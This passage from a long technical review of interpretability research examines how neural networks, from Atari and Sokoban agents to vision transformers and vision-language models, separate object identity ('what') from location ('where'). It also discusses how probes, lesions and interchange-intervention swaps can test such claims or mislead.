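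Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that a network computes its attention weights using parts that are trained together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from those parts and searched for a new set for each text, so they hadn't shown that any trained network would produce the alternative weights.

Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed several more tests. The simplest gives every word equal attention. On one set of news articles, this lowered the network's F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, only from 0.964 to 0.960. As they put it, "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". They also retrained the network from different random starting weights to see how much attention normally varies.

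In another test, they passed the attention weights to a simpler network that processed each word without its neighbours. On movie reviews, this network scored 0.905 with the original weights and 0.863 with equal weights, so the original weights contained useful information about which words mattered. Finally, they trained whole networks to reproduce the original's answers while attending to different words. They succeeded, though the attention usually couldn't differ as much as in Jain and Wallace's search. When the simpler network used weights from one of these networks, its score on movie reviews fell to 0.700.

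Wiegreffe and Pinter agree with the other side that different attention can lead to the same decision, and that this should worry anyone who wants a single faithful explanation, but they argue that attention can still provide a plausible one. The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) described the debate as unlikely to end soon. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) found in experiments with people that attention maps were a poor way to increase justified trust, even on tasks where attention agreed with other measures of importance.

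Jain and Wallace suspected that attention was misleading in recurrent networks because each word's activity also depends on the other words. The same concern applies to the Atari agent, because its vision network has a recurrent layer that passes information between neighbouring cells. The cell that receives the most attention may therefore hold information about something elsewhere on the screen. The experiment with weak weights can't rule this out, because it leaves the contents of the attended cells unchanged.

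The agent's attention also doesn't uniquely determine its "what" and "where" terms. Two agents could have identical attention maps but opposite colours because one term includes a constant, or because one agent represents position in its content channels. Retraining the agent from different random starting weights would show how much the colours vary when its behaviour stays about the same.

### Testing explanations of Atari agents

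Researchers have made many claims about Atari agents from saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that seem to matter to a network. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) collected 46 such claims from 11 papers. Forty of them proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence. None of the nine claims that relied on attention maps had such evidence.

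Atrey and colleagues then tested three explanations themselves. They used a version of the games that let them change the state of play, for example by moving an enemy. Blurring or pasting pixels, by contrast, can create pictures that the game would never produce.

The first explanation concerned Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks. Agents often open a tunnel through the wall of bricks, and saliency maps highlight the tunnel. The popular explanation is that the agent aims for the tunnel, in which case the highlight should move with it. When the researchers shifted the bricks sideways, the highlight became weaker on one side of the screen and stronger on the other, so it depended heavily on location as well as on the presence of a tunnel. The agent's response was therefore partly "where", not purely "what" as the popular explanation implies.

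The second explanation was that the agent playing Amidar, a maze game, might be using the displayed score to decide where to go next, since the score was often as salient as the player's character. Atrey and colleagues changed the score display in four ways, such as setting it to random numbers or holding it fixed. The changes affected how well the agent played, often by causing it to die early, but the score's saliency followed nearly the same pattern over time as before. So the score did influence the agent, but the saliency map didn't show much about how.

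They had the impression from watching the game that enemies were more salient when close, so they also tested whether the Amidar agent watches for nearby enemies. Over 1,000 frames, they found no consistent relationship between distance and saliency. Moving the enemies closer or farther away also had almost no effect on their saliency.

These results don't directly refute Mott and colleagues, because Atrey and colleagues tested three other kinds of saliency map, on agents with no attention system and no memory. But one of those kinds, which measures how the agent's output changes when part of the picture is blurred, is the method Mott and colleagues used to check their attention maps. They found that the two kinds of map agreed well, and that one head mainly affected the choice of action while another affected the agent's estimate of its future score. This agreement is better evidence about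 which pixels matter than it is for an interpretation such as "the agent sets a trip wire".

A good way to test the Enduro heads would be to change the game state by moving another car sideways while leaving the player's car where it was. A head that selects by content should follow the moved car, while a head that selects by location should stay in place. Atrey and colleagues warn that repeated changes would not work well on recurrent agents, whose memory can retain earlier changes. The researcher would therefore need to make one change per run, restarting from the same saved state each time.

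### Later work on attention in agents

Some later studies compare an agent's attention with a person's. *A Survey On Enhancing Reinforcement Learning in Complex Environments* (2024) describes one in which Atari agents' attention became more like expert players' as training continued. This helps us judge whether an agent looks at sensible things. But an agent and a person could look at the same car for different reasons, one because it is a car and the other because it is in the middle of the road.

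The task in *A recurrent vision transformer shows signatures of primate visual attention* (2025) is better suited to separating "what" from "where". The network sees a cue in the top left or bottom right of the screen, then a blank screen, then four striped patches at random angles, one near each corner. One patch may later rotate, and the network has to detect the change. Because the angles are random, a patch's angle doesn't indicate its position, whereas the appearance of the score display in an Atari game does. There is no patch to recognise during the blank screen, so any preference for the cued corner at that point has to come from the network's memory of the cue. Applying the corrected "what" and "where" terms to an agent on a task like this would avoid several of the problems with Enduro.

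Most agents have no channels reserved for location, so their attention scores, if they have any, don't split into "what" and "where" parts. In the maze-playing agent studied in *how does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, for example, the same channels respond to keys and gems at different strengths, and researchers have to use probes and edits to find out what the activity means.

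## Probes and edits in agents and vision-language models

Many networks have no channels reserved for location, but their design still partly separates "what" from "where". Probes and edits can help show what training adds to this separation.

### Channels and squares

Agents that play games from pictures often use convolutional layers, whose units are arranged in grids called channels. If a piece of cheese in the game moves two cells to the right, the activity it causes moves about two cells to the right in the same channel. This happens even with random weights, so the match between positions in the picture and positions in the grid is built in, and training determines only what each channel responds to.

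The individual units in such a layer are conjunctive. With one channel for each of the opening section's three shapes and one cell for each of its four positions, shape explains 18% of a unit's variation, position 27%, and their interaction 55%. "What" and "where" are separate only in how the units are arranged. This arrangement lets researchers find every unit for cheese in one channel. The layer also avoids the binding problem, because swapping two objects activates different units.

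In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network with 15 convolutional layers that another group had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the top right part of the maze. When the cheese was later placed elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top right, so it seemed to have one goal defined by an object and another defined by a place.

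About halfway through the network is a layer with 128 channels of 16 × 16 cells. Mini and colleagues looked at the activity in this layer and found 11 channels that tracked the cheese. They replaced the activity in these channels with activity from another maze, then checked the agent's most likely move at the square where the routes to the cheese and to the top right divide. Across 200 mazes, the move changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The 40% may be a substantial effect, since moving the cheese doesn't always call for a new move. The changes when the cheese was in the same place suggest that the channels also carry something besides its location.

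The researchers could also redirect the agent by setting one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a high value. The agent often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure how well this worked, they averaged the probabilities of the moves along the direct path to each target square. In mazes of 13 × 13 squares, the average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. Moving the real cheese worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking it. Squares far from the route to the top right were the hardest to target.

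Other edits changed the two goals separately. Subtracting the activity caused by the cheese made the agent less likely to go to it, and adding a vector for the top right corner made the agent more likely to go there. Applying both edits at once produced both effects. However, adding the cheese activity didn't make the agent seek cheese more, and subtracting the corner vector didn't make it avoid the corner.

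The separation between channel and grid cell is built into this network. The cheese channels are learned, but cheese is the only thing to find in these mazes, so the channels could equally represent "the target". Testing which one they represent would require a maze with several kinds of object.

### Plans in Sokoban

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that plays Sokoban, a game in which a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. The agent's three main layers combine convolution with memory and keep the 8 × 8 layout of the board. It learned from rewards and had no separate model of how the game works.

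The researchers trained one probe to predict, for each square, whether a box would later leave it and in which direction, and another to predict how the agent would next enter it. Each probe received only the 32 activations at that square and chose between up, down, left, right and never. Adding the activations from neighbouring squares hardly improved the predictions, so the network stores its plan for a square at that square. Probes that used the board instead of the network's activations did far worse.

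To test whether the agent used these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to squares on the short route and a direction vector to a square on the long one. The table gives the percentage of levels that the agent then solved by the long route, alongside the percentage after edits with random vectors of similar size.

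| Layer | Agent's route: probe vector | Agent's route: random vector | Box's route: probe vector | Box's route: random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors' results had standard deviations of up to 38 points, so some must have redirected the agent quite well by accident. The third-layer edits to the box's route give the clearest evidence, because random vectors almost never worked there.

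Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, could often read the plans of another agent of the same design without a probe. They classed 59 of its 96 channels as path channels. In the simplest of these, activity at a square means that a box or the agent will leave that square in the channel's direction. When they erased what the path channels had stored from the previous step, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, while erasing a random 37 of the path channels lowered it by 41.3%, so the path channels' larger effect is not only due to there being more of them.

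Taufeeque and colleagues also compared editing channels with editing along a probe's direction, and counted how often each changed the agent's next move as intended. For box movements, channel edits succeeded in 86.3% of cases and probe edits in 82.5%. For the agent's own movements, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. They explain that the probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan, which means that an accurate probe can still point partly at the wrong channels.

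The channels in this agent mostly stand for directions of movement. Only eight mainly represent the locations of targets, boxes or the agent, and 21 have no clear meaning. This makes the network more like Goodale and Milner's "how" than Ungerleider and Mishkin's "what". Near the output, four channels mark the next move at the agent's square, and four more spread that move across the board. This loses the location, as one would expect, because the agent outputs only a direction. Edits to these last channels changed the move in 99.7% of cases.

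As in the maze network, the grid that holds "where" is built in. The network learned separate channels for different directions, which the reward didn't specify. Taufeeque and colleagues found similar channels in four more training runs, though all used the same design.

### Memory for space without vision

A network can also learn about space without a grid. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained agents to reach a given point in simulated houses. The agents had no vision or touch and received only the goal's coordinates and their own position and heading. Their memory was an ordinary recurrent network whose units had no spatial arrangement.

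The agents reached the goal in 95.1% of attempts in houses new to them, mostly by following walls. Agents without memory almost always failed, and performance improved with longer memory, up to about a thousand steps. The agents scored 62.9% for path efficiency, where 100% means always taking the shortest path.

Wijmans and colleagues then copied an agent's final memory into a second agent, which had to make the same journey. The second agent took shortcuts and scored 85.0%, about 13 points more than second agents that started with an empty memory. That difference is a fairer measure of the memory's contribution than the difference between the first and second agents. The memory helped just as much on the journey back.

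This experiment works more like a probe than an intervention. The researchers had trained the second agent to use such memories, so its success shows that the memories contain a usable record of the house, but the first agent may not have used that record in the same way. A separate network could also draw rough floor plans from the memory. The predicted plans overlapped the real ones by 32.5%, compared with 12.5% for plans drawn from the memory of an untrained agent that followed the same path.

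These agents had nothing to recognise, so they only test "where" and can't show that networks separate it from "what". They do show that location can be stored in units with no spatial layout. Wijmans and colleagues found no conclusive evidence of such maps in agents with a depth camera. They suspect that the agents with cameras could solve the task in simpler ways. If so, an agent's need to store locations depends on what else it can sense.

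### How position enters a vision transformer

Most recent image networks are transformers. A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches and represents each one with a list of numbers called a token. It applies the same weights to every token and uses attention to pass information between tokens. Designers add a code for each patch's position, because the network would otherwise treat the patches as an unordered set.

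One method adds a vector for the patch's place to the vector for its content:

token = content + position

This is the additive form from the opening section, built in at the input. Later layers can keep the two parts separate or mix them.

The other common method, called rotary encoding, leaves the token alone and rotates the queries and keys by an angle that depends on the patch's place. Suppose the rotation is 30° per column, and that before rotation a query and a key each have length 1 and the key is 90° ahead of the query. For a query in column p and a key in column q, the attention score is

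score = cos(90° + 30° × (q − p))

A key two columns to the left scores cos 30°, or 0.87, and one two columns to the right scores cos 150°, or −0.87. The query therefore favours patches to its left, wherever the query is in the picture. This lets the network use location without storing it in any token.

Mannes, Maturi and colleagues compared two methods of encoding position in *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (2026). In networks with added position vectors, they found features for particular rows and columns, and changing these features had causal effects. Networks with rotary encoding built position inside attention and rebuilt it when the researchers withheld it. A search for "where" features could therefore succeed in one network and fail in another, even if both use location equally well.

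Transformers can also infer location from content, since sky, for example, is usually near the top of a photograph. *Positional Encodings Anchor Spatial Structure in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that spatial structure emerged even in networks with no position code, but collapsed when the researchers shuffled the patches. Some of the position information that a probe finds may therefore come from the image's content.

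In *From Edges to Depth* (2026), removing one direction out of 768 from a vision transformer's activity raised the error in estimated depth by 165%, while removing any other raised it by less than 1%. This is strong evidence that depth has a separate direction. However, the error was only 23% lower in the trained network than in one with random weights, so much of the depth that a probe can read may come from the position code rather than from training.

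### Splitting attention into position and content

Researchers can split a vision transformer's tokens much as Song and Zhong split the activity of language models, using averages over many pictures to find the position part and treating the rest as content. If a query comes from a token with content c and position p, and a key from one with content c′ and position p′, their attention score splits into four terms (leaving out the weights):

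(c + p) · (c′ + p′) = c · c′ + c · p′ + p · c′ + p · p′

The Atari agent's attention score had only two terms, one for content and one for position, because the two had separate channels. In a transformer, content and position share the same vector dimensions, so the score can also include matches between one patch's content and another's position.

*Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) measured these terms. Content-content and content-position matches together made up most of the attention, especially in deeper layers. At every layer, DINOv2, a network trained without labels, relied more on content-position matches than a standard vision transformer did.

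This result shows entanglement, but it is compatible with the nearly perpendicular directions for shape and position that Uselis and colleagues found in DINOv3, a later network in the same family. A network can store "what" and "where" along separate directions in its activity and still combine them when it computes attention between patches.

### Separating shape from colour

In *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) studied how vision transformers compare two objects. They took networks already trained on large sets of pictures and trained them further to judge whether two simple objects matched in both shape and colour. The clearest results came from CLIP, which had learned to match pictures with captions.

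In CLIP's early layers, the patches of an object mostly attended to other patches of the same object. From about the sixth layer, they attended mainly to other parts of the picture. Lepori and colleagues searched the early layers for one set of directions that held shape and another that held colour. When they copied in the activity along one set from another picture, the network's answer changed as if only the object's shape, or only its colour, had changed. These edits no longer worked from the fifth layer on.

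Lepori and colleagues found these directions by optimizing them to make the edits succeed. Critics have argued that this method can find directions the network doesn't really use, but the team's control experiment supported its interpretation.

Shape and colour are both part of "what", so the experiment doesn't separate identity from location. It does avoid a weakness of the earlier experiments with two labelled tasks, because its labels were only "same" and "different" and didn't prompt the model to separate shape from colour. CLIP's captions may have named shapes and colours, but DINOv2 was trained without captions and gave similar results.

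It also isn't universal. A network trained from scratch on the same task had no clear early stage of processing within objects, and its accuracy on new pictures was only 76.5%. Adding a training objective that pushed shape and colour into separate parts of the activity raised accuracy to 94.6%. An objective that pushed the network's attention to work first within objects and then between them helped about as much (93.9%), so separating the two properties wasn't the only way to improve accuracy.

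### Using location to look up identity

A vision-language model answers questions about pictures. Its vision encoder, a vision transformer, turns the picture into tokens, which a language model processes together with the words of the question. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and Webb, 2025) studies how one such model, Qwen2-VL-7B, keeps track of which features belong to which object.

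In one task, the model was given an image of six coloured shapes and a caption describing five of them, and had to describe the sixth. At the last word of the caption, activity in the middle layers depended mostly on the undescribed object's location, and this dependence peaked at layer 19. A few layers later, activity depended mostly on the object's colour and shape. The model seemed to locate the object first and then use that location to look up its features.

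Assouel and colleagues tested this by changing the keys of the picture's tokens, which determine where attention goes. For two places A and B, they averaged the difference between the keys over many pictures:

D = average of (key at B − key at A)

They then added D to the keys of the object at A and subtracted it from the keys of the object at B. If the keys are additive, this swaps the two location labels and leaves the contents unchanged. When asked for one object's colour, the model should then give the other's. When they made the change in layers 21 to 28, it did so 93% to 99% of the time, depending on the pair of places. The change was much less effective in earlier layers.

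Because D is an average over many pictures, the result also shows that roughly the same shift works whatever the objects are. This is some of the best evidence for an additive code of "what" and "where" in a network that nobody designed to have one. The evidence covers only the keys in a few layers, and other parts of the model may mix "what" and "where".

The location code was weaker when objects shared colours or shapes, and the model made more mistakes. In grids of nine objects, its accuracy was 99% when the objects were distinct and 89% when they shared features. Replacing the activity at the last word with the average for the same location in pictures of distinct objects raised the lower figure to 94%. In grids of sixteen, the same edit raised accuracy from 59% to 70%, compared with 79% for distinct objects. How well the model represents location therefore depends partly on the objects'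 identities.

Assouel and colleagues note a parallel with the brain's separate regions for features and space, citing Goodale and Milner. But the model has a single path, and its codes for location and features peak at different depths along it. The designers supplied the position codes but did not build in the use of location to look up features.

Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, found the same order of processing in five models from three families. They copied the activity at the last word from one run into a second run with a different picture and question. In Qwen2-VL-7B, copying the activity in layers 20–22 transferred the place of the answer, so the model named the colour at that place in the second picture. Copying the activity in later layers transferred the colour itself.

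### Where vision-language models keep location

Researchers disagree more about where the location information comes from and which tokens hold it. In *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026; a different team from ReGraph's) placed objects in a 4 × 4 grid and recorded the activity at each object's word in the question. For each place, they subtracted each object's average activity over all places from its activity at that place, then averaged the differences over objects. The result, which they call a spatial ID, is the shift b_p in the additive formula.

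Averaging produces such a shift whether or not the code is additive, so the evidence depends on edits. In 11 models, Kang and colleagues added spatial IDs chosen to reverse the model's answers about left and right or above and below in real photographs. This reversed 64.6% of answers in the median model, but random vectors of the same size reversed 29.5%. Strong edits therefore disrupt these models even when they carry no spatial meaning, and the location code itself has a smaller effect than the 64.6% suggests.

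LLaVA, a vision-language model, also partly mixes height and depth in its code for "where". Changing an object's spatial ID to a higher place made the model more likely to output "above", but also "in front". An engineer who edited height would therefore change depth too, and vice versa.

Cui and colleagues instead traced most of the location information to the vision encoder. They trained probes to tell from an object's tokens whether it came first, second or third in a row. The probes gave the same answer for the background patches above and below each object as for the object itself, forming vertical strips in the picture. Replacing only the objects' tokens didn't reliably change the model's answer, but replacing the whole strips did. Information about an object's location extends well beyond the patches that show it, so anyone who looked only at those patches would miss what the model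 relies on.

When Cui and colleagues removed the order of the objects from the image tokens, accuracy fell but stayed above chance, and the language model's middle layers formed their own code for order. The language model could partly compensate for the missing information, and this kind of backup makes lesion results hard to interpret.

Strengthening the encoder's location information also corrected mistakes about photographs. The researchers added the probes' directions to every image token, without giving the model the location of anything in the picture.

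| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Errors corrected | Errors corrected by random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | 53% | 72% | 40.2% | 9.6% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 60% | 82% | 54.5% | 13.1% |

Cui and colleagues chose the strength of the change separately for each question, which makes these figures look better than a fixed setting would, but the benefit persisted when they chose the strength on other data. More puzzlingly, directions learned from horizontal rows corrected 33% of errors about vertical relations, almost as many as directions learned from vertical columns (35%). They take this as evidence of a shared code for order. The result also means these directions don't stand for particular places such as "left", so calling them location directions may be too specific.

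The two accounts could describe successive steps. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (2026) suggests that the encoder's position code shapes the image tokens and that the language model then carries the information to the answer, though none of its experiments tests the whole chain. *Knowing Isn't Always Saying* (2026) fits this sequence. Across ten models, early layers already contained the information behind the spatial IDs, but patching the IDs changed answers only at layers somewhere between 12 and 32. *Who Is Left of Whom?* (2026) lists another proposal, that spatial relations pass through the words of the question.

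*Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* also describes a more direct intervention that changes the encoder's position code while keeping the content fixed. Mirroring the code affected Qwen2.5-VL's answers about left and right, and also made it worse at counting objects. A count doesn't include where anything is, but a model may need locations to tell one object from the next. So although the position code is built in and separate from content at its source, its effects on the model's behaviour aren't limited to questions about position.

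### Robots that follow instructions

Vision-language-action models control robots using a vision-language model with an added part that produces movements. They receive camera images, an instruction and readings from the robot's joints. They seem an ideal place to look for "what" and "where", because a robot told to pick up the red cup must both recognise the cup and reach the right spot.

So far, researchers have mostly learned to edit how robots move. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which adding vectors to a model's activity changed the speed and height of the robot's movements. *RoboIRS* (2026) takes its steering vectors from the weights of a trained classifier, much as Bush and colleagues used their probes in Sokoban. Other researchers used probes to read the spatial relations between objects from OpenVLA, a robot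 model with public weights. The edits show that some directions affect movement, but the probes don't establish that the robot uses information about objects' locations to reach for them. None of these results demonstrates any grade of separation between identity and location.

One finding suggests why a clean separation would be hard to use. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) cites a study of five robot models by Grant and colleagues, who found that averaging activity over all the tokens destroyed information the robot needed to act, even though the averaged activity could be reconstructed well. For example, an average could preserve the colors of two cups and their two positions but not which cup is in which position, so the robot could reach for the wrong one.

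## Whether a "what" and "where" description is faithful to the mechanism

Edits can show that a direction in a network affects a robot's movements, but engineers usually want to know how the network works. If its parts resemble the brain's two streams, it is tempting to reason like this:

1. The network separates "what" from "where", as the brain does.
2. Neuroscientists understand this separation in the brain.
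3. So we understand the network.

Claims that a network resembles the brain are often weaker than they sound. For example, a network that names objects from a patch of pixels can get a high brain-similarity score. Neuroscientists also don't understand the brain's streams well enough to use them to explain a network. They still disagree about whether the dorsal stream is for location or for action, and they know more about which regions matter for a task than about how those regions perform it.

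Even if both claims were true, the conclusion wouldn't follow. Two companies can each have separate sales and accounting departments and still keep their books differently.

We can still treat a split borrowed from the brain as a hypothesis that predicts what should happen when we change one part of the network. If the predictions come true, we have learned something about the network, but the evidence comes from those experiments, not from the network's resemblance to a brain.

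### Four tests of increasing strength

The easiest way to test whether part of a network holds location is to decode it with a probe, but this can't show whether the network uses the information. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) describes a control in which the researcher shifts the activity along the probe's direction, then equally far along a direction learned from shuffled labels. If the real direction changes the output no more than the shuffled one, the probe has shown only that the information is present. Shuffled labels can also check the decoding itself. In three vision-language models, *Who Is Left of Whom?* recovered objects' locations in new examples much better with real location codes than with codes made from shuffled labels.

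A stronger test is a selective lesion, in which silencing the part should make the network worse at locating objects but not at naming them. The result can depend on the method of silencing. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), setting neurons to zero and replacing their activity with activity from other inputs led to completely different conclusions about the same neurons. A double dissociation is a stronger test still, but it can occur without two distinct groups of units, as the graded layer in an earlier example showed.

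The strongest of the four tests is a swap, in which the researcher takes the location activity from one picture and inserts it while the network processes another. If the description is faithful, the network should then give a particular new answer. This is much less likely to happen by accident than the drop in performance expected from a lesion, since there are many ways to make a network worse.

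### Lesions in a microprocessor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried neuroscience's standard methods on a system that engineers fully understand. They simulated the MOS 6502, a chip with 3,510 transistors that was used in early home computers and, in a nearly identical version, in Atari's game console. They treated starting up each of three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as a "behaviour" of the chip.

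Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any one of the remaining 385 affected some games but not others. If removing one transistor stops only Donkey Kong and removing another stops only Space Invaders, the two results form a double dissociation, but neither transistor is specialized for a game. Each belongs to a simple circuit, such as one that adds two numbers, and a game fails when it needs a circuit that the removal has broken.

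Recordings of individual transistors were misleading too. The activity of a few depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn, although none of them was directly involved in setting it. A method that reduces the activity of all the transistors to a few components did better, since some components matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. But finding these signals doesn't explain how the chip carries out an instruction.

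Jonas and Kording think they would have learned more from lesions if the chip had repeated a single operation, because each game uses many circuits at once. This is a reason to be more hopeful about "what" and "where", since an experimenter can change an object's position and nothing else. But they also say that larger lesions, such as removing the whole graphics chip, might roughly separate the system's functions, and they still wouldn't call that understanding, which requires knowing how each module's outputs depend on its inputs. Finding a "where" branch in a network is similar to finding the graphics chip, because we would still need to know how the branch's outputs depend on its inputs.

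### Swapping location between two pictures

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) provides a formal way to test whether a simple algorithm describes a network. The researcher matches each variable in the algorithm to a part of the network. They change a variable in the algorithm, make the matching change in the network, and compare the outputs. If the outputs agree for every such change, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, which means that it leaves out detail but describes the causes and effects correctly.

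The usual change is an interchange intervention, the formal name for a swap. The researcher takes activity from the network's run on one input, called the source, and inserts it while the network runs on another input, called the base.

For "what" and "where", the algorithm might identify an object, locate it separately, and report both. Suppose picture A (the base) shows a circle in position 1, and picture B (the source) shows a triangle in position 4. If we run the network on A but replace its location activity with the location activity from B, it should answer "circle in position 4" if it follows the algorithm. Neither picture shows this, so the network can't get it right by repeating its answer to either one.

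A network that passes might, for example, have one unit for shape (1 for circle, 2 for square, 3 for triangle) and another for position (1 to 4). Picture A produces (1, 1) and picture B produces (3, 4). Copying the second unit's value from B to A gives (1, 4), and the network outputs "circle in position 4".

Now suppose the second unit instead holds position + shape. To find the position, the network subtracts the first unit from the second and uses the nearest position if the result is off the end of the row. Picture A produces (1, 2). If picture B shows a square in position 2, it produces (2, 4). Copying the second unit from B into A gives (1, 4), so the network outputs position 4 − 1 = 3 when it should output 2.

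The twelve scenes make 12 × 12 = 144 pairs of base and source. The shape and the position both differ in only 72 of them. If the two pictures show the same shape, the predicted answer is the answer to B, and if the object is in the same position in both, the predicted answer is the answer to A. The table shows the share of correct predictions, which Geiger and colleagues call interchange intervention accuracy.

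| What the swapped unit holds | Result of the swap | All 144 pairs | The 72 informative pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position only | A's object at B's place | 100% | 100% |
| Position + shape | Often the wrong place | 50% | 25% |
| Position, but the network uses another copy | The answer to A | 25% | 0% |
| Everything about the picture | The answer to B | 33% | 0% |

A score of 25% or 33% on all pairs can therefore mean complete failure. Geiger and colleagues allow for partial agreement, but the researcher has to choose the cutoff and the mix of inputs. The second row shows that the mix can halve the score. Partial agreement is also the usual result. Barez and colleagues write that the circuits researchers find typically explain 60–80% of the variation in a network's behaviour.

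The network in the second row does keep location separate, but along a direction instead of in a single unit, because the difference between its two units always equals the position. If we keep A's shape number and copy the difference from B, the network passes all 144 tests. Geiger and colleagues call this a distributed interchange intervention. It converts the activity into new variables, swaps one of them and converts back. Researchers often find the new variables with distributed alignment search, which trains the conversion until the swaps give the predicted answers. A failed swap may therefore mean only that the researcher swapped the wrong variable.

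Swaps in real models give mixed results. The key swap by Assouel and colleagues nearly always produced the predicted answer in the best layers. Cui and colleagues used a mirrored picture to test whether a model stores an object's absolute position or its order among the other objects. Swapping the vision encoder's output made both the position-based and the order-based answer fairly likely. When the swap could transfer only the language model's own code for order, the model almost always gave the order-based answer. An algorithm with a single "where" variable is therefore too simple to describe these models.

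Another useful check is whether a swap has no effect when none is expected. In their study of spatial IDs, Kang and colleagues used two pictures with a backpack in the same place but with the colours of the objects reversed. Swapping the activity at the word "backpack" had no effect, as expected, because the backpack's location was the same in both pictures. Swapping the activity at the colour words did change the model's answer, which suggests that the activity at these words encoded each colour's location.

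### A swap that uses a dormant route

Even a perfect result can be misleading. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that copies its input, x, to its output. We can think of x as an object's position. The three hidden units hold x, 0 and x, and

output = 0 × unit 1 + 2 × unit 2 + 1 × unit 3 = x

Only unit 3 carries the position to the output. Unit 1 also holds the position but isn't connected to the output. Unit 2 is connected but is always zero.

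If the position is 1 in picture A and 4 in picture B, their activities are (1, 0, 1) and (4, 0, 4). Suppose a researcher swaps along the direction that raises units 1 and 2 equally. The sum of these units is 1 in A and 4 in B, so the swap adds 3 to the sum in A, half to each unit:

(1 + 1.5, 0 + 1.5, 1) = (2.5, 1.5, 1)

The output is now 2 × 1.5 + 1 = 4, as predicted. But the swap used the difference in unit 1 to switch on unit 2, which the network never uses otherwise. Makelov and colleagues call this a dormant pathway.

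Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small. Given a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave something to", the model should complete it with "Mary". Earlier work had found that the model uses a signal for whether the repeated name came first or second, a kind of "where" information. They used distributed alignment search to look for this signal in a layer that, according to the earlier work, contributes little to the task, and in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output.

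They measured how much of the model's preference for the right name each swap removed. A figure above 100% means the model came to prefer the wrong name on average.

| Activity swapped | Preference removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| One learned direction in the layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| One learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
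| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

In the layer, swapping one direction had a much larger effect than swapping everything, a sign that something is wrong. Most of the effect also disappeared when the researchers removed the part of the direction that can't influence later layers. At least three quarters of the layer's dimensions have no such influence, so a search for a direction can exploit a lot of variation that the model doesn't use. In the residual stream, most of the effect remained after the same removal, and further experiments supported the view that the model uses that direction.

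Some of the researchers who developed distributed alignment search responded in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). Their main objection is that the test for an illusion also rejects correct explanations. They applied it to unit 3 of the small network, which actually carries the signal. With the positions above, removing the disconnected part reduces the output after the swap from 4 to 1.6. The misleading direction does slightly better on the same test, with an output of 2.2.

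Removing part of a direction also shortens it, which affects these figures. If we restore its usual length, the output returns to 4 for both directions, although Wu and colleagues write that restoring the length would make the drop larger. Either way, the test can't identify the misleading direction in such a small network. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the roles of the three units are artificial, because rotating the hidden layer would exchange them. They think the distinction is more meaningful in GPT-2, where the two routes pass through different components.

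Wu and colleagues also regard a swap that changes only 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything. They had reached about 85% in a study of another language model. Makelov and colleagues chose to measure preference because several components may each contribute part of a signal, and three components that each removed half of the preference would together change the answer. But this measure can make a small effect look large. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, half of the preference has gone, yet the model behaves almost the same.

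The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Wu and colleagues also found almost no information about name order in the layer. They object mainly to the word "illusion", because they see a dormant route as something about the network worth discovering. That is reasonable if the goal is to control the network, but a route the network never normally uses doesn't explain how it normally finds a location.

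Later work suggests the problem is common. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention produce activity unlike anything the network produces by itself. It also constructed examples in which such activity uses a hidden pathway and seems to confirm the hypothesis. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) describes test cases where researchers know which interventions are misleading, so they can score methods for detecting the misleading ones.

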